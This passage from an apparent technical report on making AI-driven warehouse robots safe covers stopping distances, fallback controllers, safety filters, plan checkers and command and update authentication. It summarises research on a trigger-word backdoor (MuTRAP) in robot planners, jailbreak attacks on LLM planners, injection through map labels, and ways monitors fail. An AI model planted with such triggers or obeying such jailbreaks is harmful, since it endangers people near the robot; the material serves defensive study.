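- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot. If nothing measures it, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second.
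- T_r is the robot's reaction time, from detecting the person to starting to brake.
- T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- S_s is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand or arm can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

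Suppose robot 217 has parked at a shelf, and its arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 3.33 metres per second squared. Once braking starts, the arm stops in 0.3 seconds from 1 metre per second and in 0.6 seconds from 2 metres per second.

| Part of the distance, in metres | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the arm reacts and brakes | 0.64 | 1.12 |
| Arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 | 0.20 |
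| Arm moves while braking | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Total before margins | 0.89 | 1.92 |

If the scanner stops the arm whenever somebody comes within 1 metre, the arm is safe at the lower speed, with 11 centimetres left for the margins. Then somebody raises the speed setting to 2 metres per second. If a person walks in while the arm is swinging towards them, they collide about 0.3 seconds after the person crosses the 1-metre line, with the arm still moving at about 1.35 metres per second. As in the earlier example with the base, the scanner zone hasn't changed.

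A scanner that slows the robot gradually can have the same problem. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes work cells where the robot stops when somebody enters an inner zone. When somebody is in the outer zone, the robot's speed rises linearly with their distance, from zero at the inner edge to the normal working speed at the outer edge. If somebody doubles the working speed without changing the zones, the robot moves twice as fast at every distance in between.

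The safety controller can prevent this by measuring the arm's speed itself and cutting power above 1 metre per second. The changed setting would then cause a nuisance stop instead of an injury. Alternatively, the controller can enlarge the stop zone as the measured speed rises.

The required distance can also grow even if the speed stays the same. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the reaction time increases by 60 milliseconds, the brakes weaken to a deceleration of 1.2 metres per second squared, and the allowance for sensor error grows by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres, so a gap of 2 metres is no longer enough. The weaker brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase. The slower reaction, which a software update could cause, adds 0.156 metres.

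Teams should measure stopping time and distance at the robot's top speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a separation distance of only 0.236 metres for one arm, before allowing for intrusion and errors in the person's position. The calculation uses a speed of 5 metres per second and a stop that takes 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres, but an arm braking evenly from that speed in that time would travel 25 centimetres.

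In 2025, ISO moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2, where the separation distance has its own mandatory annex, Annex L. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the original formulas moved there, so the calculation above should still apply, but a team should take the margins and default values from the annex. The edition also matters for ISO 13855, a related standard on where to place safety sensors. ISO 10218-2 still refers to the 2010 edition, while the 2024 edition has a new distance formula, according to the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics.

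ISO 10218-2 applies to robot 217's arm in a workplace closed to the public. It does not cover the hazards of driving a robot on a mobile base, for which Ding and colleagues point to ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless industrial trucks. The base also has to allow for people who are walking. The earlier example, in which it stopped in time for somebody 0.8 metres away, works only if that person stands still. At 1 metre per second, with its weaker brakes and the same reaction time, the base could stop in time for a person walking towards it only if they were at least 2.36 metres away.

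### Simplex: a simple controller that takes over

A controller that can only cut the power has the same response to small problems as to serious ones. In the *Simplex* arrangement, a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one that nobody can fully check. On robot 217, the complex controller would be the VLA, and the simple one could be a short program that slows the arm to a stop along its current path and holds it there. A third program, the switch, selects which controller drives the motors.

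The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Before each VLA command goes through, the switch predicts where the arm will be at the next check and whether the simple controller could still stop it safely from there. Suppose the arm is 32 centimetres from a steel post, approaching at 1 metre per second, and needs 15 centimetres to stop. The switch checks every 0.05 seconds, during which the arm moves 5 centimetres. The VLA keeps control as the gap shrinks to 27, 22 and then 17 centimetres. Another 5 would leave 12, which is too short to stop in, so the simple controller takes over at 17 and stops the arm 2 centimetres from the post.

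The safety case then depends on the switch, the simple controller, the sensors and the brakes, but not on the VLA, so the team can accept a new model from the supplier without proving that it always stops in time. A worse model would trigger more takeovers and finish fewer jobs, but the robot shouldn't hit the post. The arrangement fails if the post is missing from the sensor data or if an intruder can rewrite the switch. The switch and the simple controller therefore belong on hardware that can't be altered by the VLA or over the network.

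### When stopping makes the robot fall

Simplex needs a backup controller that is simple enough to trust. Robot 217 can just brake, since it has four wheels and stays upright without power, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stand. If a safety controller cuts the power in the middle of a step, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the controller was meant to protect.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap". Machine safety standards generally assume that a machine without power is safe. IEEE (2025) likewise found that most robot standards assume the robot is fixed in place or stable on its own.

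The Siemens team built a 3 by 1.5 metre test cell around a Unitree G1 EDU that moved a one-inch cube between two workstations. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, guarded the open side. If someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sent a wireless stop command. The robot was supposed to halt, stay balanced and remain still until an operator reset the system. It was also supposed to stand still if the wireless link failed.

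The team could use established methods to assess the system up to the point where the stop command left the safety controller. After that, the stop depended on the G1's ordinary computer and its balancing software, neither of which has a safety rating. Even a perfectly reliable light curtain can't compensate for an intruder who has gained access to that computer, for example through the Bluetooth flaw that Laflamme disclosed. Ding and colleagues don't claim that the complete system meets a safety rating.

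They also cite research on a fallback controller that uses a neural network to predict whether the robot can still stop safely, and takes over before a safe stop becomes impossible. This is similar to Simplex, but the network gives only a probability that the stop will work.

Manufacturers are trying other designs. The founder of Neura Robotics told Mint that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The article gives no test results to support this. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting the arms on a wheeled base with the battery low down. Agility's humanoids at an auto-parts factory work inside a plexiglass cage.

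Leaving the power on can be dangerous too. A column in Mint describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection at a 2026 conference in Beijing, fell on its back and kept moving until staff pinned it down and switched it off. The column calls for home robots to have a hardware switch that cuts power to movement. Such a switch would have helped once the robot was on the floor, but it could make a standing robot fall. A humanoid probably needs both a stop that keeps it balanced and a power cut, with a rule for when to use each.

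ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that work on ISO 25785-1, an international standard for these robots, was approved in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved, and they aim to publish it around May 2028. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. It will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part, on installing such robots, will follow. According to Mint, companies say they know of no serious injuries caused by humanoids, though few humanoids work close to people yet.

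### A safety filter on each command

A safety filter sits between the AI model and the motors, and alters or blocks commands that would be dangerous. Many filters use a *control barrier function*. This is a formula, written h, that measures how much safety margin the robot has. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

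dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

The term dh/dt is how fast the margin is changing, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets the margin shrink no faster than α times its current value. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it must approach. At the boundary, the margin may only stay the same or grow.

Suppose the arm must stay half a metre from a wall, and α is 2 per second. At 1.5 metres from the wall, the margin is 1 metre, so the arm may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 0.75 metres, the margin is 0.25 metres and the limit is 0.5 metres per second. If the VLA commands 1 metre per second there, the filter reduces it to 0.5 metres per second, the closest allowed value. A larger α lets the arm brake later.

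The condition protects the robot only if the motors can brake as hard as it requires. To follow these limits from 1.5 metres, the arm would have to brake at 4 metres per second squared, which is more than the 3.33 in the earlier example. The designer has to choose a smaller α or include the braking distance in h.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) did the latter in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. Their filter predicts how close the robot and a person would get if the robot began an emergency stop now, then subtracts a required minimum of 0.25 metres. It repeats the calculation 500 times a second, using the person's position, speed and acceleration. If it can't find a safe command, it switches to maximum braking. This resembles Simplex, except that a Simplex switch is designed to act before safe options run out.

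Their experiments show how much a strict limit can slow a robot's work. In a 15,000-second simulation using recorded human movements, a conventional speed limiter kept the arm on its path and completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, about one every six minutes. A barrier-function filter that let the arm leave its path completed 994, about one every 15 seconds. However, that arm also swung widely around the person, which could make it hit a shelf. A second version of the filter, which limited these detours, reduced the average path error by 63% in simulation and, based on the reported averages, by about 51% on a real arm.

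The conventional limiter probably does better where people come near the robot less often. But if the robots almost stop working, a warehouse manager will be tempted to turn the protection off. *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes a motion planner that could recover some of the lost time by predicting where a person will move and choosing paths on which the robot will have to slow down less. A separate safety controller still enforces the speed limit, so if the prediction is wrong, the robot loses time but stays within the limit.

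Filters often run on the same computer as the software they limit. In Hello Robot's system, one set of programs adjusts the limits 100 times a second, for example by lowering the base's top speed when the arm reaches far out and could tip the robot over. Another set checks each command just before it goes to the motors and can change a dangerous speed to zero. A settings file determines which of these programs run, so developers can easily add a check, but anyone who can edit the file can also remove one. Such a filter is useful against the AI model's mistakes, but the team still needs the independent safety controller to protect against an intruder who controls the computer.

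### Checking the whole plan

A robot can do harm while staying within every speed and force limit. Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* gives the example of a robot that puts somebody's medicine in a cardboard box and, a few steps later, puts the box in the bin. Each movement is gentle and throwing away a box is normally fine, so only a check that considers the steps together can find the problem.

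*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. The team, at Binghamton University in New York, also built MuTRAP, an attack that hides harmful behaviour in a planner until a trigger word appears. PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. The judge then checks each action in turn, given the earlier actions and the current state of the room. If it classifies the action as harmless, the language model predicts how the room will change, and the judge moves on to the next action. If it classifies the action as harmful, the robot stops.

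The researchers took 750 household plans from a simulator and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The researchers tested six language models as the judge and measured *recall*, the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that were correct. They also tried showing the judge the whole plan and room at once.

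| Judge | Whole plan at once: precision / recall | PROTEA: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 / 0.940 | 0.807 / 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 / 0.855 | 0.754 / 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 / 0.955 | 0.689 / 0.946 |

For these three models, checking step by step caught about as many harmful plans but caused more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, 31% of PROTEA's alarms were wrong, up from 7%. The judges wrongly flagged robots for walking towards a bin, turning on a second light or throwing away clean towels. The other three models benefited. Phi-4 caught only 51% of harmful plans when it saw everything at once, and substantially more with PROTEA. A team therefore has to test the method with the model it plans to use, and newer models may give different results.

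False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real warehouse, where very few plans are harmful. Suppose the fleet runs 10,000 jobs a day, one of them harmful, and the judge wrongly stops 1% of the safe ones. Staff would get about 100 false alarms for every real one, and might soon start approving every stopped plan without checking it.

Altaweel and colleagues assumed that the judge was trustworthy and had a correct description of the room, and they didn't test an attack on the judge. In their one demonstration on a real robot, they showed that the robot could carry out a harmful plan by having it throw away a medicine container. They didn't measure how well PROTEA stops such plans outside the simulator.

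*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that gives the language model a smaller role. The designer first writes general rules, such as not harming anyone. A language model uses these and a map of the robot's surroundings to write specific rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always or never happen during a sequence of actions. If there is a person in the corridor, one rule might forbid driving there. An ordinary algorithm then checks the robot's plan against the specific rules and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them. The language model never receives the user's request, so an attacker can't simply use the request to make it approve a plan.

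The researchers attacked a robot's planner with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around an AI model's refusals. They used 70 prompts covering seven kinds of harm, including knocking a shelf onto someone in a warehouse, and tried each in three simulated settings. The strongest jailbreak method succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacking program also had access to RoboGuard's internal state and the robot's map, it succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

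It also allowed all ten safe tasks, but ten is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A checker that wrongly blocks one safe task in five would still have about an 11% chance of allowing all ten, if the tasks were independent. The safe tasks also involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, which are easier to approve than moving heavy boxes near people.

The algorithm enforces whatever rules it receives, so the failures came from missing or wrong rules. In some tests, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. It also needed to reason step by step. On one set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.8% of the time without this reasoning and 4.3% of the time with it.

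Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and they didn't test it with corrupted sensor data. If the camera software fails to detect a person in the corridor, the language model is unlikely to write a rule about them. An attacker might also be able to influence the language model through the map. For instance, if the mapping software copied words from a printed sign into an object's name, those words would reach the language model.

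Neither system can check a movement that doesn't appear in the plan. "Pick up the box" is a harmless step, but the VLA controls how the arm swings, so the safety controller still has to limit the arm's movement.

Robot 217 may not need a language model to check most of its plans. It moves boxes between shelves and packing benches, whereas a household robot has to handle thousands of objects and requests. The manufacturer could restrict the planner to four actions (driving, picking up, putting down and waiting) and an approved list of places. A short, ordinary program could then reject a plan to leave a box in front of an emergency exit, because that spot isn't on the list.

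## Checking who sent a command and whether they may send it

A list of approved places limits where robot 217 can go, but a stranger who can send it commands could still drive it to any place on the list. So the robot also has to verify each command, which involves four checks:

- *Identity*: who sent the command?
- *Permission*: may this sender give this command to this robot?
- *Freshness*: is the command new, or a copy of an old one?
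- *Validity*: is the content well formed, and does it suit the robot's present state?

Engineers usually call the identity check *authentication* and the permission check *authorisation*. Sending a copy of an old command is a *replay*.

### One command from the fleet manager

Suppose the fleet manager orders robot 217 to drive to shelf 14 at no more than 1 metre per second. The message also contains the robot's number, a sequence number (80,412) and an expiry time five seconds away. The fleet manager digitally signs the whole message.

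The robot first checks the command's signature against the fleet manager's certificate. Without this check, any computer on the warehouse network could pose as the fleet manager.

The robot then looks up the fleet manager's permissions, which allow driving jobs but not changes to the safety controller. It also confirms that the message is addressed to robot 217. Without these checks, anything with a valid certificate, including another customer's tablet, could command the robot.

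Yesterday's command to drive to shelf 14 still has a correct signature today. An intruder who recorded it could send it again without knowing any key, perhaps while somebody is kneeling at the shelf. To prevent this, the robot stores the number of the last command it accepted, such as 80,411, and rejects any command whose number isn't higher. It has to keep this number in permanent storage, or it would accept old commands again after a power cut. The expiry time lets the robot reject a command that the network delivers a minute late.

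Finally, the robot checks the command's content. Shelf 14 must be on the current map, and the speed must be a number between 0 and 1.2, the limit that the safety controller enforces. It also checks its own state. If its arm is still inside a shelf, driving could pull the shelf over, so the robot refuses even a genuine order to drive until the arm is folded.

An order can pass all four checks and still be a bad idea, for example because an authorised user persuaded the planner to issue it. Preventing such orders requires other protections.

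### A control page with no login

Ghost Robotics makes Vision 60, a four-legged robot for harsh environments. INCIBE's 27 July notice, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), reports that the control page in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app did not check who was using it. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could watch its cameras, move it and operate its emergency stop.

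A robot that relies on a Wi-Fi password instead of a login is poorly protected against unauthorised commands. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an October notice about version 0.27.2, says that researchers found Wi-Fi credentials inside the app. The robot also gave network access to any device plugged into its ports.

The 2025 notice also describes a missing freshness check, which let an attacker record genuine traffic between the tablet and the robot, then replay it from another computer to take full control. Numbering the messages wouldn't have been enough, because the protocol also had no authentication and an attacker could have written the next number. A command number helps only if the sender's signature, or a similar cryptographic check, covers it.

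Checking identity only at the start of a session isn't enough either. In the 2026 notice, one flaw let someone with a modified app join while the real operator was connected and partly control the robot without the operator noticing. Another let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE reported no fix in either notice. On robot 217, only one tablet should be able to drive at a time, and every driving message should carry proof that it came from that tablet.

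### Certificates that work on other people's robots

In July 2026, a researcher using the name tokay0 showed that a certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could send commands to others. The certificate was genuine, so it passed the identity check, but the cloud service did not restrict it to the vacuum it came from. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the commands could give an attacker full control of a vacuum's software and access to its camera feed and stored maps.

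In 24 hours, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 serial numbers in one cloud region, and 673,816 of those vacuums (44%) replied to a test message. The replies show that he could reach those vacuums, but he tried the full attack only on ones he had bought. He says he told the manufacturer, SharkNinja, on 1 March. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) dates the fix to 20 July, 141 days later. SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware on 21 July that it had "completely addressed" the flaw.

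DJI's Romo vacuum had a similar problem with its owners' accounts. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own Romo with a game controller. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that his credentials also gave him camera feeds, microphone audio and maps from nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. The evidence that he could also have driven them is weaker. It comes from a social media post, reproduced in the article, that puts the number of robots at more than 10,000.

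DJI told Popular Science that it sent out fixes on 8 and 10 February 2026. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says it had found the flaw itself in late January and saw no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. The same post lists three security certifications that the Romo already held. It doesn't give their dates, but a buyer can't take such certificates as proof that a cloud service checks who owns which robot.

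Unitree's cloud service made much the same mistake when it opened key packages for any logged-in account. Checking permissions in a cloud service is convenient because the company can correct the check without updating the robots, but one error there exposes the whole fleet. Robot 217 should also keep its own list of permitted senders, so that an attacker would need a mistake in both the cloud service and the robot.

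The flaw is also easy to test for. The manufacturer can set up two customer accounts with one robot each and try every command from the first account on the second account's robot. All of them should fail. An automatic test could repeat this whenever the cloud service changes.

### Input that the robot should have refused

PolyScope 5 is the software on many of Universal Robots' arms. One of its network interfaces, the Dashboard Server, passed outside text to the operating system without making it safe first. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), an advisory from 11 May, says that an attacker who could reach the interface could run commands on the robot's controller. The company rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 5.25.1.

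The attacker needed no login, so the identity check was also missing. Even with a login, any authorised user or anyone with a stolen password could have exploited the flaw. It is safer to accept only a fixed set of commands, each with values of a known type and range, and never to build an operating-system command from received text.

*ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that factories worldwide use the software. Probably far fewer arms are exposed than run the software, because an attack works only if the owner has switched the interface on and the attacker can reach it over the network. CISA had received no reports of attacks when Universal Robots published its advisory. Owners who can't update yet can switch the interface off or limit it to trusted computers.

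The phone app for Unitree's Go2 robot dog stored owner-written programs and sent them to the robot, which ran them with full control of its computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27510* (2026) explains that the robot didn't check whether anyone had altered a program or what the program would do. Someone with access to the phone could change a program, and a harmful program in the app's marketplace could take over any robot whose owner downloaded and ran it.

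An identity check wouldn't have helped here, because the program came from the owner's phone. INCIBE lists firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 as affected. Laflamme, who found the flaw with another researcher, reports that Unitree released a fix in version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 and now reviews marketplace programs before sharing them.

### How ROS 2 protects messages inside the robot

On robot 217, a gateway program checks the fleet manager's orders and then passes them to the navigation software over ROS 2. If ROS 2 accepts messages from anyone, an intruder on the robot's network can send orders to the navigation software without going through the gateway.

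The Go2 had this weakness too. *CVE-2026-27509* in the US National Vulnerability Database says that firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and version 1.1.11 of the EDU model, had no authentication or permission check on a DDS channel that delivered programs to the robot. Anyone on the same network could send a program, but it ran only when somebody pressed a button on the controller. According to Laflamme, Unitree says it has patched the ordinary models, but it will probably leave the EDU model unpatched because of what that model offers its users.

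ROS 2 can secure these channels with a standard called DDS Security. *SROS2* (2022) describes the tools for setting it up:

1. The team creates two certificate authorities, one to vouch for identities and one to approve permissions. In practice, as ROS 2's documentation notes, the same certificate often does both jobs.
2. Each program, or group of programs, gets an *enclave*, which is an identity with its own key pair and certificate.
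3. A *governance file* sets rules for the whole network, such as encrypting all traffic.
4. A *permissions file* lists the channels that each enclave may write to or read from. The permissions authority signs it, so an intruder can't quietly add a channel.

When two programs connect, they check each other's certificates and agree on a shared secret, from which they derive encryption keys. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), a paper on the system's design, says the encryption stops outsiders from reading the data or replaying it into the network.

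Smaller enclaves put tighter limits on what a program or a stolen key can do. Under ROS 2's design notes, an enclave can cover one program, one robot or a whole swarm. If robot 217's chatbot has its own enclave with no permission to write wheel speeds, the motion controller will ignore any it sends. If every program on the robot shares one enclave, the controller will accept the chatbot's wheel speeds too. If all 400 robots share one, a key stolen from a single robot works on the rest, much as the Shark certificate did.

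DDS Security verifies who sent a message, protects against replays from outside and controls which programs may use a channel. It doesn't check the content of messages. A program that is allowed to write speeds can write 1.8 instead of 1.0, so the receiving program still has to check the number. DDS Security also doesn't help much once an intruder has full control of the computer, because they can usually read the keys of every program on it.

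### Why teams leave it off

ROS 2's security is off by default, and INCIBE reported in a 2025 notice that Vision 60 was running without it. Setting it up requires certificates and permissions files, which Ubuntu's *Robotics security* acknowledges may be unfamiliar to the average roboticist. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of attacks on four-legged robots, says that teams often go without security altogether because of this burden.

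The manufacturer also has more certificates to manage as the fleet grows. If each of the 400 robots has eight enclaves, there are 3,200 certificates. If they last a year, almost nine expire on an average day, and a robot with an expired certificate may stop working in the middle of a shift.

The SROS2 tools can record the permissions that a running robot uses. A team should read the result before signing it, because a recording from a normal day may leave out a channel that the robot uses only to recover from a fault, and it will include any access that a program has but shouldn't.

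Speed is another reason. In an early test on a wired network, *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found that security almost doubled the delay in some cases, though the software has changed a lot since then. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) averaged a million samples and found that DDS Security combined with a VPN, which encrypts everything between two computers, raised the delay to about 4.19 times the unprotected level.

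Whether a 4.2-fold increase in delay matters depends on the original delay. Motor commands sent 1,000 times a second are 1 millisecond apart, so a delay that grows from 0.1 to 0.42 milliseconds still fits between them, but one that grows from 1 to 4.2 milliseconds doesn't.

Encryption affects small messages most, because it adds the same fixed overhead to each message. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured this on hospital equipment, where the delay over a cable rose noticeably for 32-byte messages. A standard ROS speed command is only slightly larger, at 48 bytes. Protecting messages in batches reduced the overhead, but a robot shouldn't hold back a braking command until a batch fills up. For robot 217, it makes sense to keep the fastest motor commands on a private cable inside the robot and secure everything that crosses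 a network, since an order to drive to shelf 14 can easily wait a few extra milliseconds.

Turning on ROS 2's security doesn't remove every weakness. The survey of four-legged robots cites 2022 work by Deng and colleagues, who found three design flaws in it. One was in discovery, the process by which programs find each other. Another let a program keep its access after the team had cancelled the program's certificate. A team can check for this on its own robots by cancelling a spare tablet's certificate and seeing whether the robot still obeys the tablet.

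Changing middleware can also remove these checks. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that ROS 2 has given its highest level of support to Zenoh, an alternative to DDS, since 2025. DDS Security doesn't protect Zenoh traffic, so a team that switches has to set up equivalent checks and test them again.

### Emergency stops, shared tablets and owners' programs

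Anyone who sees robot 217 about to hit a person has to be able to stop it, including a visitor with no account. The red button on the robot should therefore work without any check. Restarting the robot, however, should require both an authorised person and a look at the area around it.

A stop command sent over the network is riskier to leave unauthenticated, because one intruder could halt all 400 robots, and a two-legged robot might fall over. The manufacturer can give a handheld stop button its own key, so that the devices handle authentication and the person only has to press the button. The handset might also send a signed "keep going" message ten times a second, and the robot would stop after three failed to arrive. Jamming the radio would then only stop the robot. At 1 metre per second, however, the robot would travel about 0.3 metres before it began to brake, and the team has to add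 that to the separation distance.

Technicians share tablets, which makes it hard to know who sent a command. Suppose a technician takes over a robot 60 times in a shift. If typing a password took 20 seconds, logging in would take 20 minutes per shift, and people would soon leave the tablet unlocked. Tapping a staff badge, at two seconds each time, would take two minutes. The tablet's certificate would show which device sent the command, and the badge would show who was using it. The robot could then let any technician drive it but allow only a supervisor to change its top speed.

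Owners may also want to write programs for their robots, and universities often buy robots for that purpose. Blocking all programs that the manufacturer hasn't approved would make a research robot nearly useless. It would be better to let the owner switch on a programming mode with a physical key and to run the programs in a restricted account, where they could request approved movements but couldn't alter the operating system, the stored keys or the safety controller. Researchers who need to replace the walking software itself would still find this too restrictive. A manufacturer could sell them a separate model with open channels and tell them to keep it on an isolated network.

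### When the robot can't complete a check

A robot that checks every command with the cloud would stop whenever the warehouse lost its internet connection. To avoid this, the cloud service can give each tablet a signed permit that the robot can check by itself. If a tablet gets a 12-hour permit at 8 a.m. and is stolen at 9, the thief can use the permit for another 11 hours on any robot that hasn't received notice of the theft. One-hour permits would shorten that time, but manual driving would then end an hour into an outage. The manufacturer could use one-hour permits for normal driving and 12-hour permits for driving at walking pace or slower with the key on the robot's body turned.

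The robot also needs a different response for each kind of problem:

| Problem | What robot 217 should do |
|---|---|
| A command has a wrong signature or an old number | Ignore it, record it and continue the current job |
| The fleet manager is unreachable | Finish the current step, then wait somewhere out of the way |
| A tablet stops sending while somebody is driving | Brake at once, because nobody is in control |
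| The clock is wrong after a power cut | Send the fleet manager a random number and accept only a signed reply that contains it |
| Security files are missing | Keep the driving software off and the stop functions on |
| The destination isn't on the map | Refuse the job and report the map version |

Ignoring a bad command is usually safer than stopping. If every wrong signature stopped the robot, an intruder could shut down the warehouse by sending nonsense. When the robot doesn't know the time, the random number replaces the expiry time, because a recording of an old command can't contain a number the robot has just chosen.

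Ubuntu describes two ROS 2 settings for handling missing security files. With the permissive setting, a program that can't find its files starts without protection, while with the strict setting it doesn't start. Developers often prefer the permissive setting while building a robot, but if the robot ships with that setting, one deleted folder could turn the checks off without anybody noticing.

Strict settings will sometimes leave a robot stuck in a doorway during an outage. Staff need a way to move it without bypassing the checks, such as a lever that releases the brakes while the motors have no power. Robot 217 has wheels, so two people could then push it aside on a level floor.

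## Checking that an update or model is genuine, and what that leaves unproved

An update can replace every check that robot 217 makes on its commands, including the list of permitted senders, so the robot has to check an update before any of the new software runs. Engineers have published good designs for this. AI models are harder to check, because a model file can come from the right supplier, arrive unaltered and still contain behaviour that nobody at the manufacturer knows about.

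### One update, step by step

Robot 217 runs version 5.2 of its software. The manufacturer has written version 5.3 to fix a flaw that lets an intruder take over the navigation program. A sound release would go like this:

1. Two separate computers build 5.3 from the same reviewed source code, and a program checks that the results match. If an intruder has tampered with one of the computers, the results will differ.
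2. The build also produces a component list, or software bill of materials, which names every outside library and its version. The list doesn't stop an attack, but when somebody publishes a flaw in a library, the team can look up which robots contain it.
3. Staff sign the files with private keys on a device that never connects to a network. An intruder who takes over the download server then can't sign a file of their own.
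4. The robot downloads the files and checks their signatures and fingerprints, which stops anyone from altering or swapping them on the way.
5. The robot checks the version number. Without this check, an attacker could later send it the old 5.2, which still has a correct signature, and then exploit the flaw that 5.3 fixed.
6. The robot installs 5.3 on a spare partition, a separate section of its storage. If the power fails halfway through, 5.2 is still intact.
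7. At the restart, a small program in permanent memory checks the start-up software, which checks the operating system, which checks everything else. This *verified start-up* catches changes that somebody made to the disk after installation, for example through the service port.
8. If 5.3 doesn't start properly, the robot returns to 5.2. This is a *rollback*.

The version check conflicts with rollback because it refuses the old software that a rollback restores. The robot can handle this with a hardware counter that stores the lowest version the robot will accept and can only increase. The counter might stay at 5.2 during a three-day trial of 5.3, then rise to 5.3. During the trial, an attacker could still reinstall 5.2 with its security flaw. Afterwards, the robot can't return to 5.2 even if 5.3 turns out to drop boxes, so the manufacturer would have to release a 5.4 that combines the old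 gripping software with the security fix.

### Dividing the power to sign

If one key signs everything, whoever steals it can send any software to all 400 robots. The Update Framework, an open design for update systems, divides the work among four roles with separate keys:

- The *root* role states which keys the other roles use. Several people hold root keys offline, and a change might need three of five to agree.
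- The *targets* role signs the fingerprint and size of each approved file.
- The *snapshot* role signs a list of which approvals belong together, so that an attacker can't mix old ones with new ones.
- The *timestamp* role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest. If the statement expires and no new one arrives, the robot can warn that somebody may be hiding updates from it.

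The timestamp key is used to sign so often that it has to be online, which makes it the easiest key to steal. A thief who has only that key can't approve new software, but at worst can keep robots from learning about an update.

Uptane adapts this design to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. One server holds the signed descriptions of all approved software, and its most important keys stay offline. A second server, the director, is online and selects what each car should install. The car accepts a file only if the information about it from both servers matches. Cars also send the director a signed report of what they have installed.

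The same arrangement would suit robot 217, which has separate computers for planning, motion and safety. An intruder who took over the director could choose only from files that the manufacturer had already approved. The signed descriptions should state which hardware each file is for, or the intruder could send software meant for a different arm to the motion controller.

### Files that teams leave outside the package

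A team may sign its programs carefully and then let the robot load other files without any check. These files can change its behaviour just as much:

| File | What an altered copy could do | Who should sign it |
|---|---|---|
| VLA weights | Make the arm swing wider near people | The supplier, then the manufacturer after testing |
| The planner's standing instructions, or prompt | Remove the rule to wait when an aisle is blocked | The manufacturer |
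| Warehouse map | Show floor beyond the edge of a loading dock | The site manager |
| Safety settings | Shrink the zone in which the robot stops for people | A safety engineer, with a key that no other team holds |

A site manager may change the map every week and can't wait for the manufacturer to sign each version. In The Update Framework, the holder of the targets key can authorise another key to sign certain files, so each site could have a key that is valid only for its own maps.

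The manufacturer should also sign one list with the fingerprints of all the files it tested together, except the maps. Otherwise, the robot could run genuine software with a genuine VLA meant for a longer gripper.

The robot has to check a model file before loading it, because some common model formats can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. Checking a 6-gigabyte model takes about six seconds if the robot can read 1 gigabyte per second, so developers may be tempted to skip the check at start-up.

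### Unitree's encrypted updates

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a file, but it doesn't necessarily show who made it. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), describes how Unitree mistook encryption for proof of origin. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, found the flaw.

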